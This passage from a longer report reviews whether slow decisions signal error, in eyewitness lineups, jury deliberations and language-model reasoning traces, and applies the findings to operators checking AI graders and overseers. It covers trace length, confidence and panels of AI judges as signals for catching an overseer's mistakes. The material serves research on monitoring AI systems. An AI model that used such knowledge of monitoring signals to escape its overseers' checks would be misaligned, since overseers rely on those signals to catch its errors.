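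The question has practical consequences when witnesses identify a culprit. In experiments, participants watch a staged crime and then try to pick the culprit from a lineup of similar faces. The researchers know whether the culprit is there, so they can mark every decision as right or wrong. In 2002 the psychologists Dunning and Perretta claimed that a decision time limit of 10 to 12 seconds best separated right identifications from wrong ones, and that nearly 90% of the identifications made within that limit were right.

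Later work confirmed the direction of the effect but not the rule. Weber, Brewer and colleagues (2004), in *Eyewitness Identification Accuracy and Response Latency*, examined 3,213 participants and found that accurate identifications were faster. But the time limit that best separated right from wrong identifications varied between 5 and 29 seconds across experiments, and even the best limit was often not much use.

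A follow-up, *Eyewitness identification accuracy and response latency* (2006), showed one reason for the variation. The experimenters changed the delay between the crime and the lineup. The best limit was 13 seconds when the lineup came immediately and 36 seconds when it came 15 minutes later. Witnesses also took longer with larger lineups, presumably because there were more faces to inspect. Applying a limit set under one set of conditions to another would therefore lead to misjudging witnesses.

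Describing the culprit before a lineup can also affect how well decision time predicts accuracy. In *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses* (2022), young witnesses who answered within six seconds were normally more accurate than slower ones. If they had first described the culprit, their slow decisions were accurate too, and decision time no longer predicted accuracy, though it still did for older witnesses.

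Stated confidence is a better guide to accuracy than response time. Carlson, Lockamyeir and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the strength of the confidence-accuracy versus response time-accuracy relationship*, compared the two in a pilot and three further experiments. In the pilot, 52 students each studied 40 faces. About a minute after seeing each face, they decided whether a test face was the same person and rated their confidence. The later experiments added lineups. The researchers sorted the decisions into three bands by confidence and, separately, into three by speed. The table gives the accuracy of the worst and best bands.

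| Experiment | Identifications, by confidence | Identifications, by speed | Rejections, by speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 61–95% | 78–93% | 86–88% |
| 1 | 64–96% | 78–91% | 83–87% |
| 2 | 66–93% | 74–86% | 76–77% |
| 3 | 69–93% | 76–79% | 64–68% |

The gap between bands is wider for confidence than for speed in every experiment. Speed did worst in the third, where some of the faces participants had to remember were blurred or grainy. These results favour asking for confidence over measuring speed when an operator could do either.

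Response time barely predicted accuracy when the witness rejected everyone shown (last column). A witness who recognises someone can stop searching early, but one who recognises nobody has no comparable point at which to stop. A grader that marks an answer correct because it found no mistake may be in a similar position. If so, the length of its reasoning would be less useful for detecting wrong approvals than wrong rejections, and wrong approvals are often the more serious error.

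Response time can still help predict accuracy when confidence is already known. In *Confidence and Response Time as Indicators of Eyewitness Identification Accuracy*, Seale-Carlisle, Colloff and colleagues (2019) showed 890 people online a film of a man spraying graffiti and then a lineup of six. Slow identifications were less accurate than fast ones even among witnesses who expressed similar confidence. Confidence and response time were also informative in police lineups in Houston, where investigators know that a witness who picks an innocent stand-in is wrong but can't be certain that a suspect is guilty.

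In *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups*, Mickes, Amendola and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with live people. Visitors to a science festival saw an actor for ten seconds and, minutes later, saw either the same actor or a different one. Identifications that were both fast and highly confident were more likely to be right.

Another advantage of a recorded time is that listeners don't have to interpret it. When people heard recordings of real police lineups, their beliefs about whether the witness had picked the suspect or a stand-in changed how confident they thought the witness sounded, but could not change the recorded time. Token counts have the same advantage over an observer's impression of how hesitant a reasoning trace seems.

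### When time is a valid sign

Chess provides evidence on longer and more complex decisions. Strong chess engines can rate each move, and players mostly decide how long to think. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, the study mentioned earlier, used records of professional chess and found that faster moves tended to be better. This matches the pattern for general knowledge, although a chess decision can take minutes. But a player rarely faces the same position twice, so the finding is only a between-case comparison.

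Slowness is thus a real but usually modest sign of error in people, and the best cut-off must be found separately for each task. How well it works depends mainly on whether the answer that comes to mind most easily is right. Koriat argues that it usually is, because people's knowledge comes from experience of the world they are being asked about. On this view, their ability to spot their own errors is a by-product of being mostly correct.

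A grader can be accurate overall even if the condition fails in the cases that matter to an overseer. Suppose a grader weighs seven considerations per case, as people do in Koriat's model. In 97% of cases, 90% of the available considerations favour the right verdict, and in the other 3%, 90% favour the wrong one. The grader would be wrong about 3.3% of the time, close to the error rate that Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured. About 92% of its errors would come from the misleading cases, where it would reach wrong verdicts as quickly and confidently as it reaches right ones elsewhere.

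## Does a long jury deliberation mean a doubtful verdict?

Nobody knows, because researchers can seldom find out which verdicts were wrong. In an eyewitness experiment they know who the culprit is, but a real trial is held because the facts are in dispute. As Gross and O'Brien (2008) write in *Frequency and Predictors of False Conviction*, "There are no answers at the back of the book." Jury researchers therefore either use a proxy for the correct verdict or study what makes deliberations long without assessing whether the verdicts were right.

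### The judge as a second opinion

The best-known substitute is the opinion of the trial judge, who hears the same evidence as the jury. In the mid-1950s, the lawyer Harry Kalven and the social scientist Hans Zeisel sent American judges questionnaires for their study *The American Jury* (1966). For each of 3,576 jury trials, the judge gave details of the case, the jury's verdict and the verdict the judge would have reached alone (Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, *The Hung Jury*).

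Judge and jury agreed in 78% of the trials, according to *Jury Decision Making*, a review by Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001). The jury was more lenient than the judge in 19% and harsher in 3%. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, by Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005), found essentially the same rate of agreement almost fifty years after those trials.

If every case has a correct verdict, either the judge or the jury must be wrong whenever they disagree. Disagreement in 22% of trials therefore means that judges and juries have an average error rate of at least 11%. But this doesn't show which of them makes more errors, and it leaves out cases where both were wrong. The grading study by Vaugrante and Hagendorff also misses shared mistakes. Gross and O'Brien report that statistical models built on judge-jury disagreement put wrongful convictions at up to 10% of convictions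 in jury trials. They add that it is unclear how many of these defendants would be innocent and how many would be guilty but convicted on too little evidence.

Judges and juries sometimes disagree because of their values or standards of proof rather than the facts. Kalven and Zeisel suggested that close evidence frees jurors to act on values outside the law. Farrell and Givelber (2010) re-examine this idea in *Liberation Reconsidered*. Eisenberg and colleagues found that judges tend to convict more often than juries when the evidence is of middling strength. In such cases, the jury may have misjudged the evidence or applied a higher standard of proof than the judge would.

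Kalven and Zeisel also studied hung juries, which fail to reach the agreement the law requires for a verdict. Juries hung in 5.5% of their trials. In a second round of questionnaires, they asked judges whether the evidence was easy to understand and whether the defendant's guilt was clear or a close question. In close cases, about 10% of juries hung, whether the evidence was easy or complex. In clear cases, 2% hung when the evidence was easy and 5% when it was complex. Hung juries also deliberated longer than juries that reached a verdict.

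Long deliberation therefore has some connection with close evidence. But a hung jury resembles an overseer that declines to decide, because it gives no verdict that could be wrong and prosecutors can often take the case to a new jury. The finding doesn't show whether a jury that reaches a verdict after a long deliberation is more likely to be mistaken.

### What makes deliberations longer

*Factors Affecting the Length of Time a Jury Deliberates* (Brunell, Dave and Morgan, 2009) used court records from Portland, Oregon, for 1973 to 1976, in which clerks had noted when nearly every jury began and finished deliberating. The table shows hazard ratios from an earlier version of the paper, *Time to Deliberate* (2007), which analysed 473 criminal and 657 civil trials. A ratio of 2 means that a jury still deliberating at a given moment is twice as likely to finish in the next minute, so ratios above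 1 go with shorter deliberations and ratios below 1 with longer ones.

| Factor | Criminal trials | Civil trials |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous verdict | 2.26 | 1.68 |
| Verdict against the defendant | 1.22 | 0.57 |
| Each additional charge | 0.64 | – |
| Crime against a person, such as assault | 0.66 | – |
| Each potential juror excused | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Twelve jurors instead of six | 0.94 (not significant) | 0.72 (not significant) |

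Juries unsurprisingly deliberate longer when there are more charges, because they have more to decide. The effect of jury selection is more surprising, because lawyers and the judge excuse potential jurors before the trial begins. In criminal cases, ten more excused jurors would cut the rate at which juries finish deliberating by nearly two-thirds. Brunell and colleagues interpret a high number of challenges as a sign of a hard-fought case with well-prepared lawyers on both sides.

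The published abstract calls deliberation time "an important correlate of trial accuracy", but the analysis does not measure accuracy. It also excludes as outliers the deliberations of more than 500 minutes, whose verdicts an observer would be most inclined to doubt.

Meitl, Piquero and Piquero (2017), in *Predicting the length of jury deliberations*, found that workload had a similar influence in 144 federal criminal trials in the Eastern District of Texas. Juries deliberated longer after longer trials, when there were more charges, and when more time had passed between the offence and the indictment. Deliberations were shorter for economic crimes. This study, too, examined what predicts duration, not whether the verdicts were right.

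Influence between jurors matters as well as workload. *Evidence of Herding and Stubbornness in Jury Deliberations* (Burghardt, Rand and Girvan, 2017) models how votes change in the jury room and fits the model to civil trials in Oregon and California. In each simulated minute, one randomly chosen juror may reconsider, adopting the majority's view with probability p and the minority's view otherwise. The longer jurors have held an opinion, the less likely they are to reconsider it, although this stubbornness usually grows more slowly while the jury lacks enough votes for a verdict. After each minute the jury may stop, and it is more likely to stop once it has enough votes.

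For Oregon's twelve-person juries, the best-fitting value of p was 0.87, so jurors who reconsidered usually joined the majority. Versions of the model without this herding, or without growing stubbornness, fitted the data worse. However, Burghardt and colleagues had only the final votes and total times, so they had to infer the changes of mind. Even their best model differed significantly from most of the data.

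In the records behind the model, deliberations were shortest when the final vote was unanimous and longest when about 30% or 60% of jurors sided with the plaintiff. Those shares are not far from 25% and 75%, the limits set by the three-quarters majority that a verdict required. Average deliberation time also grew roughly with the square root of trial length, so a trial four times as long had a deliberation about twice as long.

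Suppose a jury that agrees from the start takes one hour after a two-day trial, and a divided jury takes two. After an eight-day trial, the square-root rule would raise these times to two and four hours. An observer who knows only that a jury took two hours can't tell whether it was divided or had a lot of evidence to consider, but knowing the length of the trial would help.

### The effect of requiring unanimity

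The number of votes needed for a verdict also affects how long a jury deliberates. At a vote of 10–2, a jury that needs ten votes can stop immediately, while one that needs twelve has to persuade the other two jurors. The same division of opinion can therefore lead to a short deliberation in one court and a long one in another.

In Oregon, unanimous verdicts took 91 minutes on average and split verdicts took 133. This difference shows the effect of early agreement, not of a unanimity rule, because most Oregon juries did not have to be unanimous. Brunell and colleagues explain that a jury there had little reason to continue past ten votes, so the unanimous juries were almost certainly ones that agreed from the start.

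Louisiana offers a better test because it changed its rule on unanimity. The state allowed convictions by 10–2 or 11–1 until voters required unanimous verdicts for crimes committed from 2019. A 2020 Supreme Court decision extended the requirement to all new verdicts. The Times-Picayune and The Advocate's *Louisiana DAs warned unanimous verdicts would cause a slew of hung juries* (2024) compared trials before and after the change. Juries hung in 4.6% of nearly 2,000 earlier trials and 4.4% of 542 later ones. Lawyers told the newspaper that deliberations had become longer, but the comparison did not include deliberation times.

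One Baton Rouge murder trial shows how requiring a unanimous verdict can lengthen deliberation. According to the forewoman, eleven jurors settled on manslaughter fairly quickly, but the twelfth thought murder was more appropriate. The jury returned a manslaughter verdict after about two and a half hours, once the last juror agreed. Under the old rule, eleven votes would have been enough.

Experiments with mock juries, in which volunteers deliberate on a staged or written case, give mixed results on whether requiring unanimity lengthens deliberation. Some of those in Devine and colleagues' review found that it did, at least when most jurors favoured conviction, and others found no difference. Mock juries are poorly suited to the question because experimenters usually limit deliberation time, typically to 30 minutes.

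An observer also cannot use a jury's votes under one rule to work out what it would have decided under another. Hans and colleagues warn that juries assess the evidence less thoroughly when a majority is enough for a verdict. The extra time a jury spends under a unanimity rule may therefore go partly to reviewing the evidence more carefully and partly to persuading the last jurors.

### The first vote

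A jury's first vote predicts its verdict much better than any of these influences on time do. Kalven and Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 trials and reconstructed the juries' first ballots. The side with a majority on the first ballot won more than 90% of the time.

The National Center for State Courts, an American research organisation, later collected far more data from Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. *A Jury of One* (Waters and Hans, 2009) analysed questionnaires that 3,497 jurors completed after serious criminal trials. When at least eight of twelve jurors, or a similar share, favoured conviction on the first vote, the jury convicted in 89% of cases. When a similar majority favoured acquittal, the jury acquitted in 87%. Juries were more likely to hang when the first vote was close.

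Judges' and jurors' ratings of the strength of the evidence both predicted the jurors' votes and the juries' verdicts. Hans and colleagues found no hung juries among the cases that jurors rated least ambiguous. Judges were less good at recognising when a case was hard for the jury. In 75.5% of trials they rated the case as less complex than the jurors did, and their ratings showed no difference in complexity between cases with hung juries and the rest. But the jurors gave their ratings after deliberating, so those who failed to agree may have called the case complex for that reason.

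Kalven and Zeisel concluded from the first ballots that deliberation matters little. But a first ballot may come after much discussion. About four in ten jurors in the later study said their jury first voted in the middle or later stages. Deliberation can also overturn a large majority. In 11 of the 89 cases with a strong first-vote majority for conviction, the jury acquitted.

The final vote can hide disagreement that the first vote would show. Waters and Hans asked jurors what verdict they would have given as a "one-person jury". In 38% of juries, at least one juror would have decided differently from the jury as a whole. Of these 351 jurors, 269 went along with the majority. Some may have reported what they thought before deliberating, so the figures could overstate how much private disagreement remained at the end.

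The same questionnaires offer some evidence linking effort with hidden doubt. Jurors rated, from 1 to 7, how much time and effort their jury had spent trying to persuade people to agree. The average was 4.6 among jurors who agreed with the verdict, 5.1 among dissenters who gave way and 6.3 among those who held out and hung the jury. Effort spent on persuasion thus appears to increase with disagreement, although the ratings rely on jurors' memories rather than measured times.

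A jury's vote is stronger evidence of the correct verdict when the jurors judge independently. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely before the vote and twelve jurors each have an independent 70% chance of being right. A 7–5 majority is then right 84% of the time, and a 9–3 majority more than 99%. Real jurors see the same evidence, may share the same misunderstanding and influence one another before they vote, so a lopsided vote is weaker evidence than the calculation suggests. Burghardt and colleagues cite theoretical work in which correlated votes can make a jury less accurate than a single juror.

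### Verdicts later shown to be wrong

Exonerations provide some evidence of mistaken verdicts. Innocence Project New Orleans (2020), a law office that represents prisoners with claims of innocence, listed 62 Louisiana cases that ended in exoneration. The law allowed a split verdict in 33 of them, and at least 15 of those convictions were by split vote. In each of these split-vote cases, at least one juror had voted against convicting someone who was later exonerated.

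This doesn't establish that split convictions are less reliable. To show that, we would need to know what share of all Louisiana convictions were by split vote, and the office's brief to the Supreme Court doesn't compare that share with the exonerations. If the share was also near 45%, a split vote would not indicate a higher chance of error. Another 17 of the exonerated defendants had capital trials, in which all twelve jurors had to agree, so unanimous verdicts can also be wrong.

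No study appears to have tested whether convictions after long deliberations more often end in exoneration, or whether judges more often disagree with slow verdicts. A study of judges' disagreement would need to account for the type of verdict. When judge and jury disagree, the jury has usually been more lenient, and in the Oregon criminal trials acquittals took longer than convictions. Judges could therefore disagree more often with slow verdicts simply because more of them were acquittals, even if deliberation time were unrelated to error within either type of verdict.

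The nearest evidence concerns the police investigation before the trial. Gross and O'Brien compared 105 people exonerated after being sentenced to death with a random sample of 137 who were executed. Identifying the defendant took an average of 230 days from the crime in the exoneration cases and 93 days in the execution cases. If the executed defendants were all guilty, the ranges of times that Gross and O'Brien report imply that longer investigations predict wrongful convictions with an AUROC of about 0.65.

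They had thought it just as likely that investigators would make mistakes by settling on a suspect too quickly. That happens too, as 36% of the exonerated defendants were identified within ten days. A long search probably means that good evidence was hard to find, so this result is about differences in difficulty between cases. It also concerns weeks or months of detective work, and a jury may quickly accept the evidence that work produces.

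### What applies to a panel of AI judges

An operator with several AI judges can record each one's verdict before it sees the others', which gives a cleaner first vote than most juries provide. The split among these verdicts should be a better measure of how close the case is than the panel's total running time, which also depends on the amount of material and the number of votes required. If the judges then confer, the operator needs to keep the original verdicts, because a unanimous final vote may include judges that first voted the other way.

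Several influences on jurors have no clear equivalent in an AI panel. Jurors get tired, want to go home and may find it unpleasant to hold out against eleven other people. AI judges might still follow a majority they can see, but we can't predict how often from values fitted to Oregon juries. Copies of one model may also share more of their mistakes than twelve people with different backgrounds do, which would make their agreement less trustworthy.

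A model reasoning alone has no first vote to record. Its reasoning trace may alternate between two answers, but these passages aren't independent opinions. The operator can get something closer to a ballot by running the model several times on the same case, though this requires extra computation, which measuring trace length does not.

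## Do language models reason longer when they are wrong?

Language models usually reason longer when they are wrong. On most of the question sets with known answers that researchers have tried, wrong answers come with longer reasoning traces on average. How well trace length separates wrong answers from right ones depends heavily on the task, with an AUROC barely above chance on some multiple-choice tests and above 0.9 on some mathematics problems. Much of the pattern arises because hard questions lead to both more reasoning and more mistakes. All of this evidence comes from models answering questions, not judging other people's answers.

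### Knowledge questions

In 2025 the computer scientist Alexandros Dimakis pointed out that DeepSeek-R1, an early open reasoning model, produced longer traces when its answers were wrong. Devic and colleagues tested whether trace length could identify individual errors in six open models, four with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and two with 7 billion. Each started as a version of Qwen2.5, which doesn't write a long trace before answering, and was trained further to write one. Comparing them with Qwen2.5 shows what that training changed.

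The models answered questions from ten datasets. Three prompts also asked for their confidence as a phrase such as "highly likely", a number from 0 to 100, or probabilities for several candidate answers. In Qwen2.5, reasoning length was a weak signal of error. After reasoning training, length predicted errors about as well as stated confidence, with average AUROCs within about 0.03 of each other for every model. Length worked about equally well when the prompt asked only for an answer.

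For one of the larger models, OpenThinker2-32B, the average AUROC was 0.73, but the datasets differed widely:

| Dataset | Type of question | AUROC of trace length |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 0.810 |
| MedQA | Medical exams | 0.795 |
| MMLU | Exams in many subjects | 0.787 |
| MMLU-Pro without mathematics | Harder exams in many subjects | 0.785 |
| SciQ | Science exams | 0.749 |
| NonambigQA | Facts with one clear answer | 0.746 |
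| MediQ | Clinical cases | 0.681 |
| MedMCQA | Medical entrance exams | 0.666 |
| Folktexts | Predictions about people from survey data | 0.643 |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level questions | 0.616 |

The low score on Folktexts is unsurprising. Its questions are about things, such as income, that a description of a person doesn't settle, so a model can be wrong without having struggled. SuperGPQA is very difficult, and Devic and colleagues found that both length and stated confidence tend to be less informative where a model gets many answers wrong. Accuracy in the study ranged from 37% to 90%, which doesn't cover graders like those that Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured, which were right 96.5% of the time.

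OpenThinker2 is also a favourable example for length. Length nearly always did better than stated confidence on this model. Devic and colleagues think this is partly because its developers used the length of DeepSeek-R1's traces as a guide to which training questions were difficult.

Trace length and stated confidence don't flag exactly the same errors. Among answers that OpenThinker2 gave with the same stated confidence, those with longer traces were less often right. Devic and colleagues therefore put both measures on a common scale and added them. For the larger models, the sum did better than either measure alone in 110 of 120 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. An operator could compute the sum without knowing which answers were right, but would need a batch of past cases to set the scale.

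### Two other explanations

Harder questions may need more steps, so Devic and colleagues tested whether trace length reflects only difficulty. They gave OpenThinker2 10,000 mathematics questions that GPT-4o had rated for difficulty. Traces that led to correct answers grew steadily longer as the rating rose, so length does reflect difficulty. But length also predicted errors better than chance among questions with the same rating, including the hardest.

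This control is incomplete because two questions with the same GPT-4o rating may still differ in how hard they are for OpenThinker2. Devic and colleagues acknowledge that another measure of difficulty, such as how often a model solves the question over many tries, might explain more of the effect. They had only one answer per question, so they could not compare right and wrong attempts at the same question.

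The way models are trained might also make their wrong answers longer. Many reasoning models learn through GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which a model writes several answers to each question and training makes the better ones more likely. The original version divides the reward or penalty for each answer by the answer's length, so each token in a wrong answer of 4,000 tokens is penalised a quarter as much as each token in one of 1,000. The model may therefore learn to write longer answers when it is wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes the division.

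Devic and colleagues trained a small Qwen2.5 model with each version. Averaged over the ten datasets, the AUROC of length rose from 0.558 before training to 0.585 with GRPO and 0.591 with Dr. GRPO. Length can therefore become more informative even without the division. But the rise is small, and about two-thirds of the rise under Dr. GRPO comes from TriviaQA and NonambigQA.

The experiment also does not explain why the six main models scored so much higher. All six learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, either directly or by starting from a model that had. DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, so the six may have picked up R1's tendency to write at length when wrong. Because they all learned from R1's traces, they are also weaker evidence about reasoning models in general than six unrelated models would be.

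### Mathematics and multiple choice

In a later study, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) reports much higher scores and disputes that reasoning training is responsible. The study mainly examines how often a model's wrong answers coincide, but it also measures how well output length identifies errors. It covers eight open models, counting each of two Qwen3 sizes twice, once with reasoning switched on and once with it off. The other four are two Olmo-3 reasoning models and two Gemma-3 models that have had no reasoning training.

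Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times, for a total of 74,944 answers across all models. Three of the five benchmarks (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) contain math problems that the model must answer without being given options. The other two, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, are multiple-choice tests with four and ten options respectively.

On the mathematics problems, length had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965, depending on the model and benchmark. On the multiple-choice tests, the range was 0.521 to 0.798, which includes nearly all the scores in the table above.

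Reasoning made no clear difference on MATH-500. The average AUROC was 0.872 for the reasoning models and 0.878 for the others, and the larger Gemma-3 model had the highest score, 0.929. Althoubi had predicted in writing that the reasoning models would show a stronger link. Turning on reasoning made Qwen3's output about 4.5 times as long, but longer output doesn't necessarily provide a better signal.

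Althoubi argues that answer format explains why the two studies disagree. Open-ended mathematics problems vary greatly in how much work they need. A model can finish an easy one in a few lines but needs pages for a hard one, so sorting answers by length roughly sorts them by difficulty, and most mistakes occur on the hard problems. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B with reasoning was right 96% of the time, and it answered only 25 of the 500 problems wrong two or more times in eight attempts. A signal can therefore score well on MATH-500 just by being high for a small group of hard problems. Althoubi contends that length varies much less on knowledge and multiple-choice questions.

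Lucky guesses also lower an uncertainty signal's score on multiple-choice tests. A model that doesn't know the answer will sometimes pick the right option by chance, and nothing in its output can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Althoubi estimates that 53% of the smaller Gemma-3 model's correct answers on GPQA-Diamond were lucky guesses. If so, even a perfect signal of whether the model knew the answer would predict correctness with an AUROC of only 0.735.

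The same limit applies to an overseer that answers "correct" or "incorrect". Suppose it can determine the right verdict in 80% of cases and guesses in the rest, for an accuracy of 90%. One in nine of its right verdicts is then a lucky guess, which no signal can distinguish from a wrong guess. The best possible AUROC is therefore 8/9 + (1/9 × 0.5), or 0.94. But guessing can't explain most of the gap between formats. With ten options on MMLU-Pro, the limit was at least 0.98 for every model, yet the AUROC for length never exceeded 0.80.

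Format may not be the cause either. All three open-ended benchmarks consist of competition mathematics or similar problems, so the subject changes along with the format. In the study by Devic and colleagues, the score was highest on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer, but it was nearly as high on MedQA, which is multiple-choice. Giving models the same problems with and without answer options would test the effect of format more directly.

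Reasoning training may still strengthen the length signal a little outside MATH-500. Althoubi reports how far each model's AUROC dropped on the other four benchmarks combined. Subtracting those drops leaves AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.78 for the four reasoning models and 0.71 to 0.73 for the other four. The MATH-500 result shows only that a model can have a strong length signal without reasoning training. Only the two Gemma-3 models test that properly, because Qwen3 has had reasoning training even when its reasoning is switched off.

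These results suggest that the strength of the signal from an overseer's reasoning length depends more on how varied its tasks are than on how many verdicts it can give. An overseer that checks proofs of three to forty lines could produce a strong length signal even though it answers only "correct" or "incorrect". Much of that signal would reflect the length of the proofs, which the operator can see without running the overseer.

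### How far the lengths overlap

Newer models show the same pattern. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1 on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, covering general exams, olympiad mathematics, graduate-level subjects and trivia. It collected three answers per question. On every benchmark, the median wrong answer was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one.

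Length is a weaker guide to individual answers than these ratios suggest. The lengths of right and wrong answers overlap substantially, and the average AUROC was only 0.686, with little difference between the models. Suppose the median right answer takes 2,000 tokens and the median wrong one takes 4,000. If about two-thirds of the answers in each group fall within a factor of 2.7 of that group's median, which is plausible given how much the lengths vary, the AUROC is about 0.69 and about a quarter of the right answers are longer than the median wrong one. If one answer in five is wrong, about two-thirds of the answers over 4,000 tokens are still right.

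The ratios also pool the three models, which have different typical lengths. Magistral 1.1 was right 65% of the time and the other two almost 80%. If a less accurate model also writes more, pooling makes wrong answers look longer even when length is unrelated to error within each model. Braun and colleagues calculated the AUROCs separately for each model, which avoids this problem and makes them the better guide for an operator with a single overseer.

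### Different solvers on the same puzzle

None of these results separates the effect of a hard question from the effect of a bad attempt. Wang came closer by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle, using published data on people and six open reasoning models. The main test used 400 visual puzzles, with 4,091 human attempts. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few examples of a pattern applied to coloured grids and has to produce the next grid.

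Models tended to produce longer traces on puzzles that took people longer, but the correlation was modest (0.16 to 0.30). Wang then separated comparisons within cases from comparisons between cases. The table shows Wang's estimates as percentages, with the two extremes in the last column.

| | Solved attempts, compared with failed ones at the same puzzle | Puzzles everyone solves, compared with puzzles nobody solves |
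|---|---|---|
| People | 27% longer | About 40% shorter |
| Models | 21% shorter | 70% shorter |

People spend less time on easier puzzles, but on any given puzzle, those who solve it have usually spent longer than those who don't. This is partly because they do more work. When Wang adjusted for the number of changes each person made to the grid, the extra time on solved attempts fell by about half. If the two comparisons aren't separated, there is almost no difference in time between people's right and wrong answers.

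Models write shorter traces on easier puzzles, and their solved attempts at a given puzzle are shorter than their failed ones. But trace length differs much more between puzzles than between solved and failed attempts at the same puzzle. Length therefore predicts a model's errors on this task mainly because harder puzzles produce longer traces.

Wang found a similar pattern on a set of short stories that test intuitive reasoning about physical and social situations. On the same story, people took about 10% longer to give right answers than wrong ones, although this difference could be due to chance. The models' reasoning traces were about 28% shorter for right answers than for wrong ones.

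Relational reasoning problems, which ask whether a conclusion follows from statements about how things are related, were an exception. Overall, all six models wrote longer traces when they were wrong, but when Wang compared the models with one another on the same problem, right answers had traces about 36% longer. The longer traces for wrong answers overall therefore came from differences between the problems.

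The result reversed again when Wang analysed people and models together. People contributed about 20,000 attempts, so the estimate of how long each problem normally takes depends mostly on them. After adjusting for that estimate, the models' right answers were about 39% shorter than their wrong ones. Each model made only five to eight errors on this task, too few to settle which result is closer to the truth.

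The visual puzzles have the opposite problem. The four models with the most usable data failed about 80 to 95% of them, and one, QwQ-32B, solved only 20 of 400. A pattern based on so few successes may not hold for an overseer that is rarely wrong.

More importantly, the data contain only one attempt per model at each puzzle, so the comparison is between models that solved a puzzle and other models that failed it. A puzzle may be easy for one model, which solves it quickly, and hard for another, which writes a long trace and fails. Differences in how hard a puzzle is for each model could then explain the whole result. The human data have the same limit, because they don't identify which attempts came from the same person.

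These results therefore can't show which of the accounts of decision time described earlier is correct. That would take repeated attempts by one solver at the same case. Althoubi's released data include such attempts, with the length and grade of every one, so other researchers could compare a model's right and wrong attempts at the same problem.

### Graders that react to length

Every AUROC depends on how the answers were marked, and marking errors can make length look informative when it isn't. Suppose a model gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and half of each group are long. Length is then useless, with an AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose the grader marks all the wrong answers correctly but also rejects a tenth of the long right answers, perhaps because it misses their conclusions. There are now 145 marked errors, 95 of them long. The AUROC rises to 0.59, but only because length predicts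 the grader's mistakes.

According to Althoubi, Santilli and colleagues showed in 2025 that how well token count performs as an uncertainty signal can depend on how answers are marked. Token count was competitive with other signals when software marked answers by how closely their wording matched a reference answer, but it came last when the marking method wasn't affected by length.

Althoubi avoided most of the problem by comparing only the final number or option letter with the key. A few answers still contained no usable option. The smaller Gemma-3 model, for instance, gave a calculated value instead of a letter in 7% of its GPQA-Diamond answers. These counted as wrong and tended to be long, so Gemma-3's multiple-choice scores for length are somewhat too high. The mathematics scores aren't affected.

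Devic and colleagues used a language model to mark the answers. Their results may still be right, since a model can recognise a correct answer in unfamiliar wording that a simple comparison would reject. But the survey by Ilia and Aziz showed how much a poor automated judge can change the ranking of uncertainty signals. Having people mark a small sample with equal numbers of long and short answers would show whether the judge makes more mistakes on long ones.

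An overseer's verdict is easier to grade because it is a single word, but the reference verdict it is graded against may be wrong. If another model supplied the reference, and that model also makes more mistakes on long or complicated cases, the length of the overseer's reasoning may appear to predict the overseer's errors when it partly predicts errors in the reference.

### Traces that run out of tokens

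Researchers usually limit how many tokens a model may generate. A trace that reaches the limit often ends without an answer, which counts as an error in most accuracy figures. It is also among the longest traces in the study, so length appears to predict an error that is already obvious from the missing answer.

In Althoubi's study, the limit was 32,768 tokens. On MATH-500, fewer than 1% of responses reached it, so this effect explains little of the high scores there. On the harder AIME competition problems, the four reasoning models reached the limit in 8 to 11% of attempts, and 25 to 35% of their errors were responses with no answer.

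Cut-off traces can raise the AUROC considerably when they make up a large share of errors. Suppose 30% of errors are cut-off traces, each longer than the trace of any right answer, and length has an AUROC of 0.75 for the remaining errors. The overall AUROC is then 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.75), or 0.825. An operator would gain nothing from the increase, because a missing verdict already shows that the case needs another look.

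Leaving these cases out creates a different problem. They may well include many of the longest failures, and without those, length can look less useful than it is. Braun and colleagues excluded responses that reached the limit or had no readable answer, even though they allowed two of their models 65,536 tokens. On olympiad mathematics, this removed about 7% of Qwen3.5's responses. The model got 87% of the rest right, but only 81% of all its responses had a confirmed right answer. Wang could score one model's answers to only 119 of 400 visual puzzles.

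A token limit can also distort a comparison between models. *ShorterBetter* (Yi, Wang and Li, 2025) trained models to write traces 50 to 80% shorter while keeping their overall accuracy. On AIME, a 7-billion-parameter model's average trace length fell from 11,382 to 5,288 tokens, and the model's accuracy rose from 37% to 53%. The limit during testing was 16,000 tokens, so some of the improvement may have come from the model finishing traces that would previously have been cut off, rather than from better reasoning.

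The safest approach is to report cut-off traces separately and calculate the AUROC only for verdicts the overseer gave. An operator also needs to choose the token limit before setting a threshold on length, because lowering the limit later would cut off some long traces before they reach a verdict and could change the error rate among the long verdicts that remain.

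## Do revisions and words of doubt say more than length?

Simple counts of revisions and words of doubt are mostly another way of measuring length, because long traces contain more of both. An operator may learn more from where the revisions occur, whether a check follows the doubt, and whether the trace settles on an answer before it ends. As with length, none of the evidence comes from overseers.

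### How researchers count revisions

The easiest method is to search the trace for certain phrases. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the products of chemical reactions and counted phrases from a fixed list. The list includes reversals such as "wait" and "hold on", revisions such as "let me redo", and branches such as "alternatively". "Wait" alone accounted for 87% of the reversal matches, but a model may write it before correcting a mistake or before rechecking a correct step. The list also includes "rather than", which a chemist may need just to say which atom reacts. Aneesh and colleagues had not checked the list against human labels, and they used it only to compare conditions.

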